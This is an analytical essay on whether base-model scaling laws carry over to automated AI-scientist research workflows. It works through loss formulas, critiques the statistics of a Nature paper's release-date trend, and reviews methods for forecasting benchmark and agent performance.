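# Do scaling trends in base models carry over to AI-scientist workflows?

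## Scaling laws, post-training and AI-scientist workflows

In an AI-scientist workflow, language models propose research ideas, write and run experiments, analyse the results and often write the paper. The best-known example is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presented it in *Nature*. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) puts the system's cost at about $15 per paper and describes dozens of later systems that adapt the idea to particular fields.

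The language models behind these systems have improved in a fairly regular way. Larger models trained on more text predict text better, by an amount that a short formula describes. This formula, called a scaling law, relates performance to model size, data or compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a computation takes). A scaling law for the text predictor is not enough to predict the future quality of automated research, because it doesn't cover the several layers of further training, software and computing needed to produce a finished paper.

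### Pretraining loss and the scaling law

A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, or numerical weights, to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average negative natural logarithm of that probability, so lower is better and zero would mean perfect prediction. A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further.

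*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted power laws to the way loss falls with model size and training time. The version most researchers now use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

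$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from the fit.

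The published constants turned out to be off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure, refitted the formula, and traced the problem to rounding and to an optimiser that had stopped too early. (Chinchilla is the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann's team trained to test its predictions.) Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these, one can work out what a tenfold increase in size buys when the training set stays at 300 billion tokens:

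| Parameters | Size penalty | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 2.31 | 10.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 2.11 | 12.1% |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 2.02 | 13.2% |

The last column is e^−L, the geometric mean of the probabilities. Each tenfold increase in model size divides the size penalty by 10^0.3478, or about 2.2, and doesn't change the other two terms. So the loss falls by 0.20 at the first step and 0.09 at the second. With this much data, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 1.95. The model size in the last row is outside the range that Hoffmann's team trained.

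A drop of 0.2 in loss does not show which tasks a model can now do. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an older model four times its size. Chinchilla predicted text better on every part of a large test collection, and its average on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, was more than 7 percentage points higher, at 67.5%. Yet it did worse than Gopher in college mathematics (32% against 37%), econometrics and formal logic. Each of those subjects has only a hundred or so questions, so chance may explain part of the lower scores. Still, better text prediction brought uneven gains even on exam questions, which are closer to text prediction than running an experiment is.

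### The layers on top of a base model

Post-training means all training after pretraining. Its simplest form is fine-tuning, in which the model keeps learning to predict the next token, but on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as requests paired with good answers. After fine-tuning, a model that might have continued a question with more questions answers it instead. *Athanor* (2026) isolates post-training by having four AI agents, each with eight graphics processors, try to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model of about four billion parameters, by designing and running further training. The parameter count N and the pretraining data stay fixed, so any gain has to come from post-training.

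In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the model needs no example answer to imitate. Where a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers use this method to produce reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Size alone is a poor predictor of how well these models reason. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested four reasoning models of 32 billion parameters on mathematics and science questions. On the hard questions, the models' longer chains of thought reached the right answer 5%, 34%, 45% and 58% of the time. The four models also differ in other ways, so these gaps cannot be attributed entirely to post-training.

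A model on its own only produces text. To do research, it needs a harness, which is software that runs its code, returns the output, keeps notes and determines the next prompt. The language model that the harness calls is the backbone model. The harness defines much of the research procedure. *MLReplicate* (2026) reproduces the settings file for the second version of The AI Scientist. In that file, the user sets the number of parallel workers, the maximum number of attempts in each of four stages, the number of repeat runs, and separate models for writing code, giving feedback and judging figures. Developers can improve the harness without changing the model, and *RSI-Master* (2026) cites two methods that do only this, Meta-Harness and Self-Harness.

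Inference-time compute is the compute used to run a model rather than train it. It can go into sequential work, such as a longer chain of thought or repeated revision, or into parallel work, such as fifty independent attempts followed by a vote. A research workflow can also use it to run more experiments. When a system has many candidates, it chooses among them using a score called the search signal, such as accuracy on held-out data or another language model's rating. More compute does not always help. Agarwal and colleagues tested beam search, which keeps several partial answers going at once, and found that accuracy stayed flat or fell as they increased the number of partial answers.

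L(N,D) has no term for any of these layers, so it could predict loss exactly without predicting how good the research is.

### The steps of a workflow

The AI Scientist has two versions, one that extends a human-supplied code template and one that writes its own code from scratch. Each run of the template-free version takes from several hours to more than fifteen. Lu and colleagues describe the process in enough detail to list its steps.

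1. Idea. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 drafts proposals that resemble the abstract of a paper, with a problem, a method and an expected result.
2. Literature check. The system searches databases of published papers and drops ideas that come too close to existing work.
3. Code. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan for an experiment and a Python program to carry it out.
4. Experiment. The harness runs the program, for an hour at most, and sends any error message back for debugging. The work moves from a basic working version to the tuning of settings, then to the main experiments, and last to ablations, which remove components to see what each contributes. In every stage a tree search tries many variants, and a language model picks the one that seeds the next stage.
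5. Analysis. The system repeats experiments with different random seeds, computes means and standard deviations, and draws figures, which GPT-4o criticises.
6. Paper. A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 writes the manuscript and revises it over several rounds.
7. Review. The Automated Reviewer, a language-model reviewer that runs on o4-mini, writes five reviews under the guidelines of a leading machine-learning conference. A further call combines them, as a human area chair would, into a decision to accept or reject. The review form includes an overall score from 1 to 10.

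The workflow thus uses five different models. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026), a version of the same article with a long supplement, explains that the team chose a model for each role through small pilot runs. Replacing "the model" in such a system may therefore mean replacing only one of the five.

When Lu and colleagues write that improvements to "the base models" raise the quality of the papers, they mean the backbone models, which are commercial products such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet that have already gone through post-training. Their finding therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from pretraining.

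Some workflows submit a solution to a machine-learning competition instead of writing a paper. The usual measure is percentile rank, the share of human competitors on the leaderboard that the solution would beat.

### Three meanings of "carry over"

Someone who says that the gains of base models carry over to research may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim concerns only direction, that a better base model gives better research. One could test it by changing the base model while keeping the post-training recipe, the harness and the inference budget fixed, and seeing whether the results improve. Two base models and enough repeat runs can answer the question for one workflow.

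A claim about rate is a claim that improvement comes at a stable, measurable pace, such as a fixed number of points of review score for every tenfold increase in training compute. Testing it takes many models spread over a wide range of compute, and a score on which one point means the same at the bottom as at the top. No research workflow has anything like 400 comparable runs on 400 different models. Even for pretraining loss, with hundreds of runs available, the rate has been hard to estimate. The constants that Hoffmann's team first published imply that about 70 training tokens per parameter is best for a model of Chinchilla's scale, whereas the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues implies about 20, the ratio the team had used. The practical advice to increase model size and data in proportion has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025)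 confirmed it.

Extrapolation assumes the most, because the rate has to hold beyond the range anyone has measured. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested this for loss. It took a grid of 134 training runs at Meta, set aside 40 with the largest models or the most data, and fitted the formula above to the rest. The formula's average error was 0.8% inside the measured range, but 5.2% on three runs with about ten times the compute of the largest in the grid. At a loss near 2, an error of 5.2% is about 0.1, which is more than the gain from 10 to 100 billion parameters in the table above. Adding an exponent that lets model size and data interact reduced the error on the same three runs to 0.7%, although the two formulas had differed by only half a percentage point inside the range. Three runs is a small sample, and on a second, larger grid neither formula had a clear advantage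 at the far end (2.5% against 2.3%). Still, the first result shows that formulas that are hard to tell apart within the measured range can diverge quickly beyond it.

Research scores are even harder to extrapolate because they are capped. A review score cannot exceed 10, nor a percentile rank 100, so a linear trend in either cannot continue indefinitely.

Lu and colleagues report that papers from The AI Scientist score higher when the backbone model is more recent, and conclude that this "strongly implies" that future versions will be substantially more capable. That may well be true, but the result shows only the direction of the trend. Extrapolating from it also requires a rate of improvement and some reason to expect that rate to last.

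### Four horizontal axes

Studies of AI research systems use four different quantities on the horizontal axis, and a slope measured against one does not convert into a slope measured against another.

Model size is the number of parameters, N, while training compute, C, also depends on the number of training tokens, D. Each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass, so C ≈ 6ND. Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) and Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) took roughly equal compute, but Chinchilla performed better. Between these two models, performance falls as size grows, and the scores differ even though compute is nearly the same. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) accordingly estimates loss as a function of compute, L(C), separately from loss as a function of size and data, L(N,D).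 L(C) follows only the best result at each compute budget, while estimating L(N,D) takes good runs across a grid of model and dataset sizes.

Outsiders can always plot scores against release date, because companies announce their models but often don't disclose parameter count (N) or training tokens (D). A later model usually has more training compute, but it also tends to have newer data, different post-training and a longer chain of thought, and a plot against dates mixes the effects of all of these. The slope also depends on how fast developers increase compute. If they increased it half as fast, scores would rise by fewer points per year, even if each unit of compute improved them as much as it does now.

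General capability, a pooled score over many benchmarks, is the closest measure of what a workflow actually calls because it tests the model after post-training. But the score is itself an outcome, so its correlation with research quality means that two sets of tests agree and doesn't show what it would take to raise either. If the index contains many coding tasks, some of that agreement is there by construction.

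A single article can conflate release date with model scale. Lu and colleagues plot paper scores against model release dates, then write that "model scale" plays an important role in output quality, although their plot has no information on scale.

Inference-time compute complicates scaling trends because it can change a result while the model stays the same. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, compared Claude Opus 5.0 at its maximum reasoning effort with a heavier setup of the same model that cost 53% more in total. The heavier setup was 1.38 times as efficient in its use of experimental compute, which *TasteVal* equates with 1.4 months of progress along its trend over time. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is also consistent with no gain. If the gain is real, it came without any change in the model's release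 date, training compute or number of parameters.

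## The AI Scientist result: paper scores against model release date

The best-known evidence that better models produce better automated research comes from the *Nature* article on The AI Scientist. Yamada and colleagues had the system write papers with different backbone models, scored the papers with the Automated Reviewer, and plotted each model's average score against its release date. The fitted line slopes upward. They concluded that paper quality "consistently improves" with release date and that better models will continue to improve it. Sakana AI called the result "a clear scaling law" in its announcement of the article.

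The upward trend is probably real, but the published significance level almost certainly overstates the evidence for it. Several other things changed between the oldest and newest models on the plot, so the slope doesn't measure the effect of better models alone.

### Thirteen points from two pipelines

The axis covers two years, from July 2023 to July 2025, and the plot has 13 labelled points. The oldest is GPT-4 and the newest is Gemini 2.5. In the supplement, Yamada and colleagues list the exact versions they used:

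| Developer | Labels on the plot | Versions in the supplement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4o (twice), o1, o3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 (June 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024), o1 (December 2024), o3 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 3, Sonnet 3.5 (twice), Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Sonnet (February 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) |
| Google | Gemini 1.5, Gemini 2.0, Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (June 2025) |

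The models labelled on the plot don't match those listed in the supplement. GPT-3.5 Turbo is in the supplement but has no label on the plot, while Sonnet 3.7 has a label but is missing from the supplement. GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.5 each have two labels but only one listed version. The second label may stand for a later version of the model, or the team may have run one version through both pipelines. Most likely the list is incomplete, but anyone who wanted to repeat the regression would have to guess which models went into it. Whether GPT-3.5 Turbo was included matters most, because it came out before all the labelled models and a point at the far end of a line strongly affects the slope.

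Each point on the plot is the average score of only a few papers. For the template-based version of The AI Scientist, it covers three papers, one on each of three research ideas. For the template-free version, it covers six papers, two write-ups of each of three ideas. Two write-ups of the same idea are likely to resemble each other, so we learn less about a model from these six papers than we would from papers on six different ideas.

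The template-free runs had a fairly large search budget of 64 to 72 experiments, with 16 in each of the last two stages and "16 or 20" in each of the first two. The supplement doesn't match the limits of 16 and 20 to particular models, so some models may have had a slightly larger budget than others.

The vertical axis shows scores from 0 to 6, out of a possible 10. The team describes the papers from recent models as approaching borderline quality for a conference workshop. The legend gives R² = 0.517 and P < 0.00001 for the fit but omits the slope. The shaded band around the line is labeled as a 95% confidence interval in the legend but as the standard error in the caption. A 95% interval is about twice as wide as a band of one standard error on each side.

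### What the P value counts

R² is the share of the variation in scores that a linear trend over time accounts for, so an R² of 0.517 leaves a little under half unexplained. Newer models could easily write worse papers than older ones with that much unexplained variation, so "consistently" is a strong word for this result.

P is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if release date and score were unrelated. The published value is below one in 100,000, which is remarkable for a plot with 13 points on it. One can check it, because for a straight line fitted to n independent observations, R² and n together determine P. The first step is to compute the test statistic t:

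$$t = \sqrt{\frac{R^2\,(n-2)}{1-R^2}}$$

The second is to look up t in Student's distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. With R² fixed at 0.517, the results are:

| Observations (n) | What they could be | t | P (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | different model names on the plot | 3.10 | 0.013 |
| 13 | labelled points | 3.43 | 0.006 |
| 30 | the fewest that give P below 0.00001 | 5.47 | 0.000008 |
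| 42 | the fewest papers the plot could rest on | 6.54 | 0.00000008 |

If the regression used the 13 averages on the plot, P should be about 0.006, several hundred times the published limit of 0.00001. A line through 13 points would need an R² of about 0.84 to reach that limit. Giving more weight to the averages taken over six papers wouldn't help, because the regression would still have only 13 points.

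So the team must have counted something more numerous than models, probably papers. Some points are based on three papers and others on six, so the plot covers between 42 and 75 papers, and any number in that range gives a P well below 0.00001. This is an inference, because the supplement describes how the team computed each point but doesn't specify what the regression treated as one observation. It would be consistent with a separate experiment on search budgets, where the team counted five reviews of each of six papers as 30 samples.

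Counting papers in this way is a mistake if the regression treats them as independent. Suppose GPT-4o writes weak papers for a reason unrelated to its release date, such as stopping debugging too early. All of its papers then pull the regression line in the same direction. More papers from GPT-4o give a better estimate of its quality, but they don't add another model, and the claim is about models. A regression on each model's average score would avoid the problem, as would a mixed-effects model, which uses individual papers but gives each model its own random offset from the line.

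A corrected analysis might still give a P value below 0.006. If the published R² of 0.517 does come from individual papers, it is lowered by random variation between papers by the same model. Averaging each model's scores removes that variation, so the R² for the averages would be higher. For example, if half of the unexplained variation is between papers by the same model, the R² for the averages would be 0.68 and P about 0.0005, which would still be good evidence of an upward trend.

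On the other hand, even 13 may overstate the number of independent tests of whether newer models are better. The models come from three companies, and successive models from one company share much of their training data and methods, so five related models from OpenAI are not quite five independent tests.

The data do not show precisely how closely paper quality follows release date. If 0.517 is the R² of 13 independent averages, Fisher's transformation of the correlation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.83 for the true R². Release date could therefore explain almost none of the variation in paper quality between models, or most of it.

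### What else changed between 2023 and 2025

The plot does not show what made the newer models better, and their product names don't reliably indicate their size. Anthropic's Sonnet is a middle tier between the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus. The supplement lists two Pro models and one Flash model from Google, and Flash is the lighter and cheaper line. A later release date therefore doesn't always mean a larger model.

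The five most recent models on the plot are reasoning models or can work as one, while the eight earlier points include no such models. In December 2024 OpenAI released the version of o1 that the team used, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed in 2025. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 can reason at length before answering if the user switches this on. A regression on release date therefore can't separate gradual improvement in base models from the one-off arrival of a new kind of post-training.

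The pipeline also changes along the release-date axis. Sakana AI's first release of The AI Scientist worked from templates and a later version did not, but the plot puts papers from both on one line. The research topics also differ: for this plot, the template-free version worked with two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, whereas the template-based version starts from existing code, such as a program that trains a small language model on Shakespeare.

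It is hard to say in which direction the change of pipeline skews the trend. Tree search gives the template-free system many more attempts at an experiment, which should improve its papers, but the system also has to write its program from scratch, which should make them worse. Running the same models through both versions and plotting a separate line for each would show the effect of the pipeline.

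A single jump in scores can look much like a steady trend. For example, 13 models might be released at equal intervals, with the first eight all writing papers that score 3 and the last five all writing papers that score 4, because a new training method or pipeline arrived in between. A straight line through these scores would have an R² of 0.71, well above the 0.517 that Yamada and colleagues found. Their R² therefore doesn't show whether scores rose steadily or jumped. The difference matters because after a jump, there is no particular reason to expect the next model to do better than the last.

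Yamada and colleagues are also not entirely clear about which models they replaced in the template-free version, which normally divides the work among several. In the main text, they describe the comparison as one between "core" models. In the methods section, they refer to the plot right after explaining that Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code by default, which suggests that they changed only the code writer. If so, o3 would have supplied the ideas and criticised the code for every template-free point, and a model from 2024 would have been carrying out the ideas of o3, which dates from April 2025.

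If newer models handled the other steps of the workflow, they would raise the older models' scores, so the slope among the template-free points would understate the difference between a complete 2024 system and a complete 2025 system. The plot would also be narrower than it appears, because it would show how much a better coding model improves the papers but not how much a better model for generating ideas does.

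Even the code writer's settings differ between models. In the supplement, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a limit of 8,192 tokens per reply and Claude Sonnet 4 has a limit of 20,000. Their sampling temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses each token, also differ. A higher limit lets a model write a longer program in one reply. This could reasonably count as part of what makes the newer model better, since developers raise these limits as their models improve. But the comparison is between models as their users would run them, not under identical conditions.

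Even with these caveats, someone who had used The AI Scientist with GPT-4 in 2023 and with Gemini 2.5 in 2025 would very likely have received higher-scoring papers the second time, and for many purposes that is the interesting fact. But Sakana AI goes further in its announcement, concluding from the "scaling law", falling compute costs and rising capabilities that future versions of the system will be much more capable.

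The term doesn't fit the plot, because a developer can't scale up a release date the way they can scale up parameters or training tokens. The plot also has no published slope, so there is no rate in points per year to compare with later results. "A clear trend", the phrase Yamada and colleagues use in the body of the article, is a much better description.

### The Agentic Scientist

In October 2026, researchers at Sakana AI published a successor, *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), which compares models more carefully. It describes a system that gives each research step to a coding agent, a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands on its own for long stretches. It uses the same reviewer as before with a new workflow.

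A complete run, which the team calls a campaign, starts from a working program and an evaluator that scores any modified version. In each cycle, one agent proposes a hypothesis, a plan and a list of checks that the work must pass, but it may not run any code. A second agent then writes and tests variants of the program within a fixed evaluation budget. Several workers can run these cycles in parallel and share their conclusions. When the search ends, the system takes the best program, runs baselines and ablations to find out which changes mattered, and writes a paper in which each claim must cite a recorded result. An audit agent checks the draft for numbers and conclusions that go beyond the data.

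For the comparison, the team prepared five machine-learning tasks by hand:

| Task | What the system tries to improve | Hardware and time per search iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Learned optimisation | a small neural network that trains other networks | 2 H100 processors, 150 minutes |
| World models | predictions of coming frames in the video game Pong | 4 H100 processors, 180 minutes |
| Sparse autoencoders | a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into separate features | 2 H100 processors, 60 minutes |
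| Tabular data | predictions on real data tables after training on artificial ones | 4 H100 processors, 150 minutes |
| Hyperparameter optimisation | a method for finding good settings in few trials | 8 processor cores, 30 minutes |

An H100 is a graphics processor that Nvidia makes for data centres. Each campaign had 20 iterations, so the search in a world-model campaign could take up to 240 processor-hours.

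The models ran in four harnesses. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code ran four models each. Pi and OpenCode, which work with models from several developers, ran three each. Each of these 14 harness-model pairs ran on five tasks, for a total of 70 campaigns. All models ran at high reasoning effort.

Lange and colleagues averaged paper scores over the five tasks and found that newer model releases "tend to be associated with higher reviewer scores". This is a more cautious description than Sakana AI gave of the earlier result. Lange and colleagues also report that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness. When each company's models ran in that company's own harness, the trend was clearer for Claude models than for GPT models.

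The best papers fit the same pattern. The team selected the paper with the highest reviewer score on each task, using final task performance to break ties. Anthropic's Opus 5 wrote four of these five papers. It ran in three of the 14 pairs, so it would be expected to write about one if all pairs were equally good. The fifth paper came from DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which cut the prediction error on Pong by 49% against a reference program. Flash is the lighter model in DeepSeek's range, so on that task a lighter model finished ahead of the flagships.

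This is a better test than the *Nature* plot. All the models worked on the same five tasks in the same workflow, with the same number of iterations, so a change of pipeline doesn't complicate the result as it did in the earlier plot. All ran at high reasoning effort, so the comparison doesn't mix models that reason with models that don't. Each campaign also produces a measured task score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper. On four of the five tasks, campaigns with better task scores also received better reviews.

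The 70 campaigns were divided among 14 pairs and five tasks, so each combination was run only once, and one can't tell a good model from a lucky run. Luck is a serious possibility, because Lange and colleagues saw substantial differences between runs of the same system in a separate experiment on training a language model to solve mathematics problems, which had three runs per setting. Averaging over tasks helps, but there are only five.

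The 14 pairs also seem to include only nine different models, because GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each appear in more than one harness. This is a milder form of the problem with the earlier regression. Testing Opus 5 in three harnesses provides more information about Opus 5 and the harnesses, but all three results share one release date.

Runs with the same number of iterations can also differ in cost and compute. In the mathematics experiment, Moonshot's Kimi K3, running in Pi, scored about as well as an Opus model in Claude Code for 75% less in fees. A model that writes more at each step uses more inference-time compute over 20 iterations. If newer models write more, part of their advantage in the comparison comes from that extra compute.

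One also can't extend the line in the *Nature* plot with the new scores, because the workflow, tasks and models all differ. The reviewer differs slightly too. Lange and colleagues give o4-mini a sample paper with its review as an example, whereas Yamada and colleagues tested such examples but left them out of their final configuration. A paper that scores 5 in one study might therefore not score 5 in the other. The second study supports the direction of the first one's trend, with newer models and a cleaner design, but it can't show whether the rate of improvement has changed.

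The difference between Claude and GPT models calls for some caution because each trend rests on only four models. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to reach the usual significance threshold of P = 0.05. A sample this small could easily hide a real improvement among the GPT models, and chance could exaggerate the improvement among the Claude models.

If the difference is real, however, it weighs against a single law linking release date to research quality. Both companies' newer models are generally more capable than their predecessors, yet the gain in paper scores would depend on whose models one used. The mathematics experiment suggests one way this could happen. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, followed the wording of the task more strictly than the other models and never tuned the program's settings after changing the algorithm, which limited how far it could improve the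 result. How literally a model takes its instructions depends heavily on its post-training. A company could therefore improve its base model considerably and still see little change in the papers if the new model stops tuning too early.

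## How a better base model changes the success of a multi-step research run

Before a lower pretraining loss can improve a paper, it has to raise the model's success at particular tasks, such as fixing a bug or choosing a statistical test, and those tasks then have to go right in the same run. One bad experiment can spoil a project in which everything else worked. The gain can shrink or grow at either step.

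### From loss to task scores

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but a task score can stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly. Part of the reason is all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts only if all five are right. A model that gets each token right 40% of the time gets the whole answer right about 1% of the time (0.4^5). Raising per-token accuracy to 60% lifts the score to only 8%, but another 20-point gain, to 80%, lifts it to 33%.

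On multiple-choice tests, the model's answer is the option with the highest probability, so the probability of the correct option can rise from 20% to 30% without improving the score if a wrong option is at 35%. Loss depends only on the probability of the correct text, not on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites Schaeffer and colleagues for a version of this explanation of why task scores have been so hard to predict from scale.

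At the upper end the curve has to flatten, since no score exceeds 100%. The result is an S-shape. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted it with a short formula:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and C is training compute. A and α are constants that the team fitted separately for each benchmark. To see the shape, take an invented task on which a small model scores 1%, and choose α so that ten times the compute halves −ln Q:

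| Training compute | −ln Q | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4.61 | 1.0% | |
| 10× | 2.30 | 10.0% | 9.0 points |
| 100× | 1.15 | 31.6% | 21.6 points |
| 1,000× | 0.58 | 56.2% | 24.6 points |
| 10,000× | 0.29 | 75.0% | 18.8 points |
| 100,000× | 0.14 | 86.6% | 11.6 points |

The second column shrinks at a perfectly steady rate, while the gains in accuracy first grow and then fall.

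Krajewski and colleagues at Apple tested the formula by training models of up to 17 billion parameters and scoring them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the constants on the smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on the worst benchmark, a set of school mathematics problems. A more common method predicts loss first and then converts loss into accuracy. In a separate comparison, two versions of that method had average relative errors of 6.4% and 6.7%, against 2.0% for the direct formula. The team attributes the difference to first-stage errors that grow in the second stage.

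Earlier the same year, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

The 39% figure is somewhat strict. A task counts as "predictable" only if its trend is close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task that follows a clean S-curve counts as a failure. There is a reason to exclude S-curves, since it's hard to tell from the flat part when the steep part will begin. But some of the 28 tasks are irregular only by this standard.

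Their other findings are harder to dismiss. On one reading-comprehension test, which of two training corpora looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or computer code. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean curve in one study but changed direction in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

I think both papers' conclusions can hold. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe and data mix fixed, and excluded scores within 5 points of guessing from the fit. When they trained on web text alone, their models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics. They accept that scores become predictable only above a compute threshold that varies by task, and only for a given data mix. A company that scales up its own recipe can meet those conditions, but someone who swaps GPT-4o for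 Claude Sonnet 4 in a research workflow can't, because the two models differ in data and recipe in ways that only their developers know.

These experiments all concern base models, but research workflows use post-trained models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied post-trained models using scores from about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. This upper boundary fit an S-curve in the logarithm of compute well. They then fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve,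 so the same pretraining compute could yield higher scores than before.

Zhang and colleagues found that a base model with more compute often scored below one with less, while the best post-trained models improved much more consistently. A base model's own test scores can therefore be a poor guide to what a developer could build from it. The curve held over time, but the check covers only amounts of compute that occur in both periods, so it doesn't show whether the curve extends to larger models. Accounting for compute also improved accuracy less than one might expect. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve.

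### Predicting agents from ordinary benchmarks

Outsiders don't know the training compute of most commercial models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, introduced a five-step method that doesn't require it. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they kept the S-curve of earlier benchmark scaling laws but replaced a model's scale with its measured capabilities.

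1. Collect a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. Ruan and colleagues used 77 base models from 21 families, with tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills.
2. Reduce the columns. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so principal component analysis can replace the columns with a few weighted sums, or components. The first is roughly an average of all the tests and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models. The second gives most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming. Together the three account for about 97%.
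3. Check the components against compute. Within one family, such as Llama 2, the first component rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute.
4. Fit an S-curve from the components to the task of interest.
5. Leave the strongest models out of the fit, predict their scores, and compare.

The curve in the fourth step is

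$$E_m \approx h\,\sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 S_{m,1} + \beta_2 S_{m,2} + \beta_3 S_{m,3}), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

E_m is model m's error rate on the task, and the three S values are the model's component scores. The β values and h are fitted parameters, where h is the maximum error rate, which lies between 0.8 and 1 and is usually 1.

Ruan and colleagues applied this to AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model acts over many rounds. They used instruction-tuned models and held out the top tenth (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard). A curve fitted to models no stronger than GPT-3.5 predicted the held-out scores accurately, even though they were more than 10 points above any score used in the fit. The programming test carried a large weight on both collections.

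Three held-out scores are not many. The method also needed GPT-4's results on seven ordinary tests as input, so it could not have predicted anything about GPT-4 before the model existed. It uses scores on tests that are easy to run to estimate the score on one that is harder to run. Stronger evidence comes from a different set of tasks, which earlier researchers had thought models master suddenly. Ruan and colleagues published their curves for these tasks in May 2024 and found that September that the curves still fit when checked against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

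The low-dimensional structure also holds for current models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks, though less than a quarter of the table was filled. Two factors explained over 90% of the variation where models shared the same benchmarks, and a two-factor method recovered hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. For 27 models released after the data used to predict them, the median error was 4.8 points, given five known scores per model. That is probably close to the best achievable, since changing the harness alone can move a score by more than 5 points.

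*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested which single number best predicts benchmark scores. The team worked through 38 models in order of release, always fitting on older models and predicting newer ones. The first principal component had the lowest typical error, at 6.8 points. The error was 8.0 points for Elo ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, 10.2 for training compute, and 14.6 for release date, the horizontal axis of the *Nature* plot. The error for release date fell to 8.2 points when the team predicted only the best models of each period and used the date to estimate the first component.

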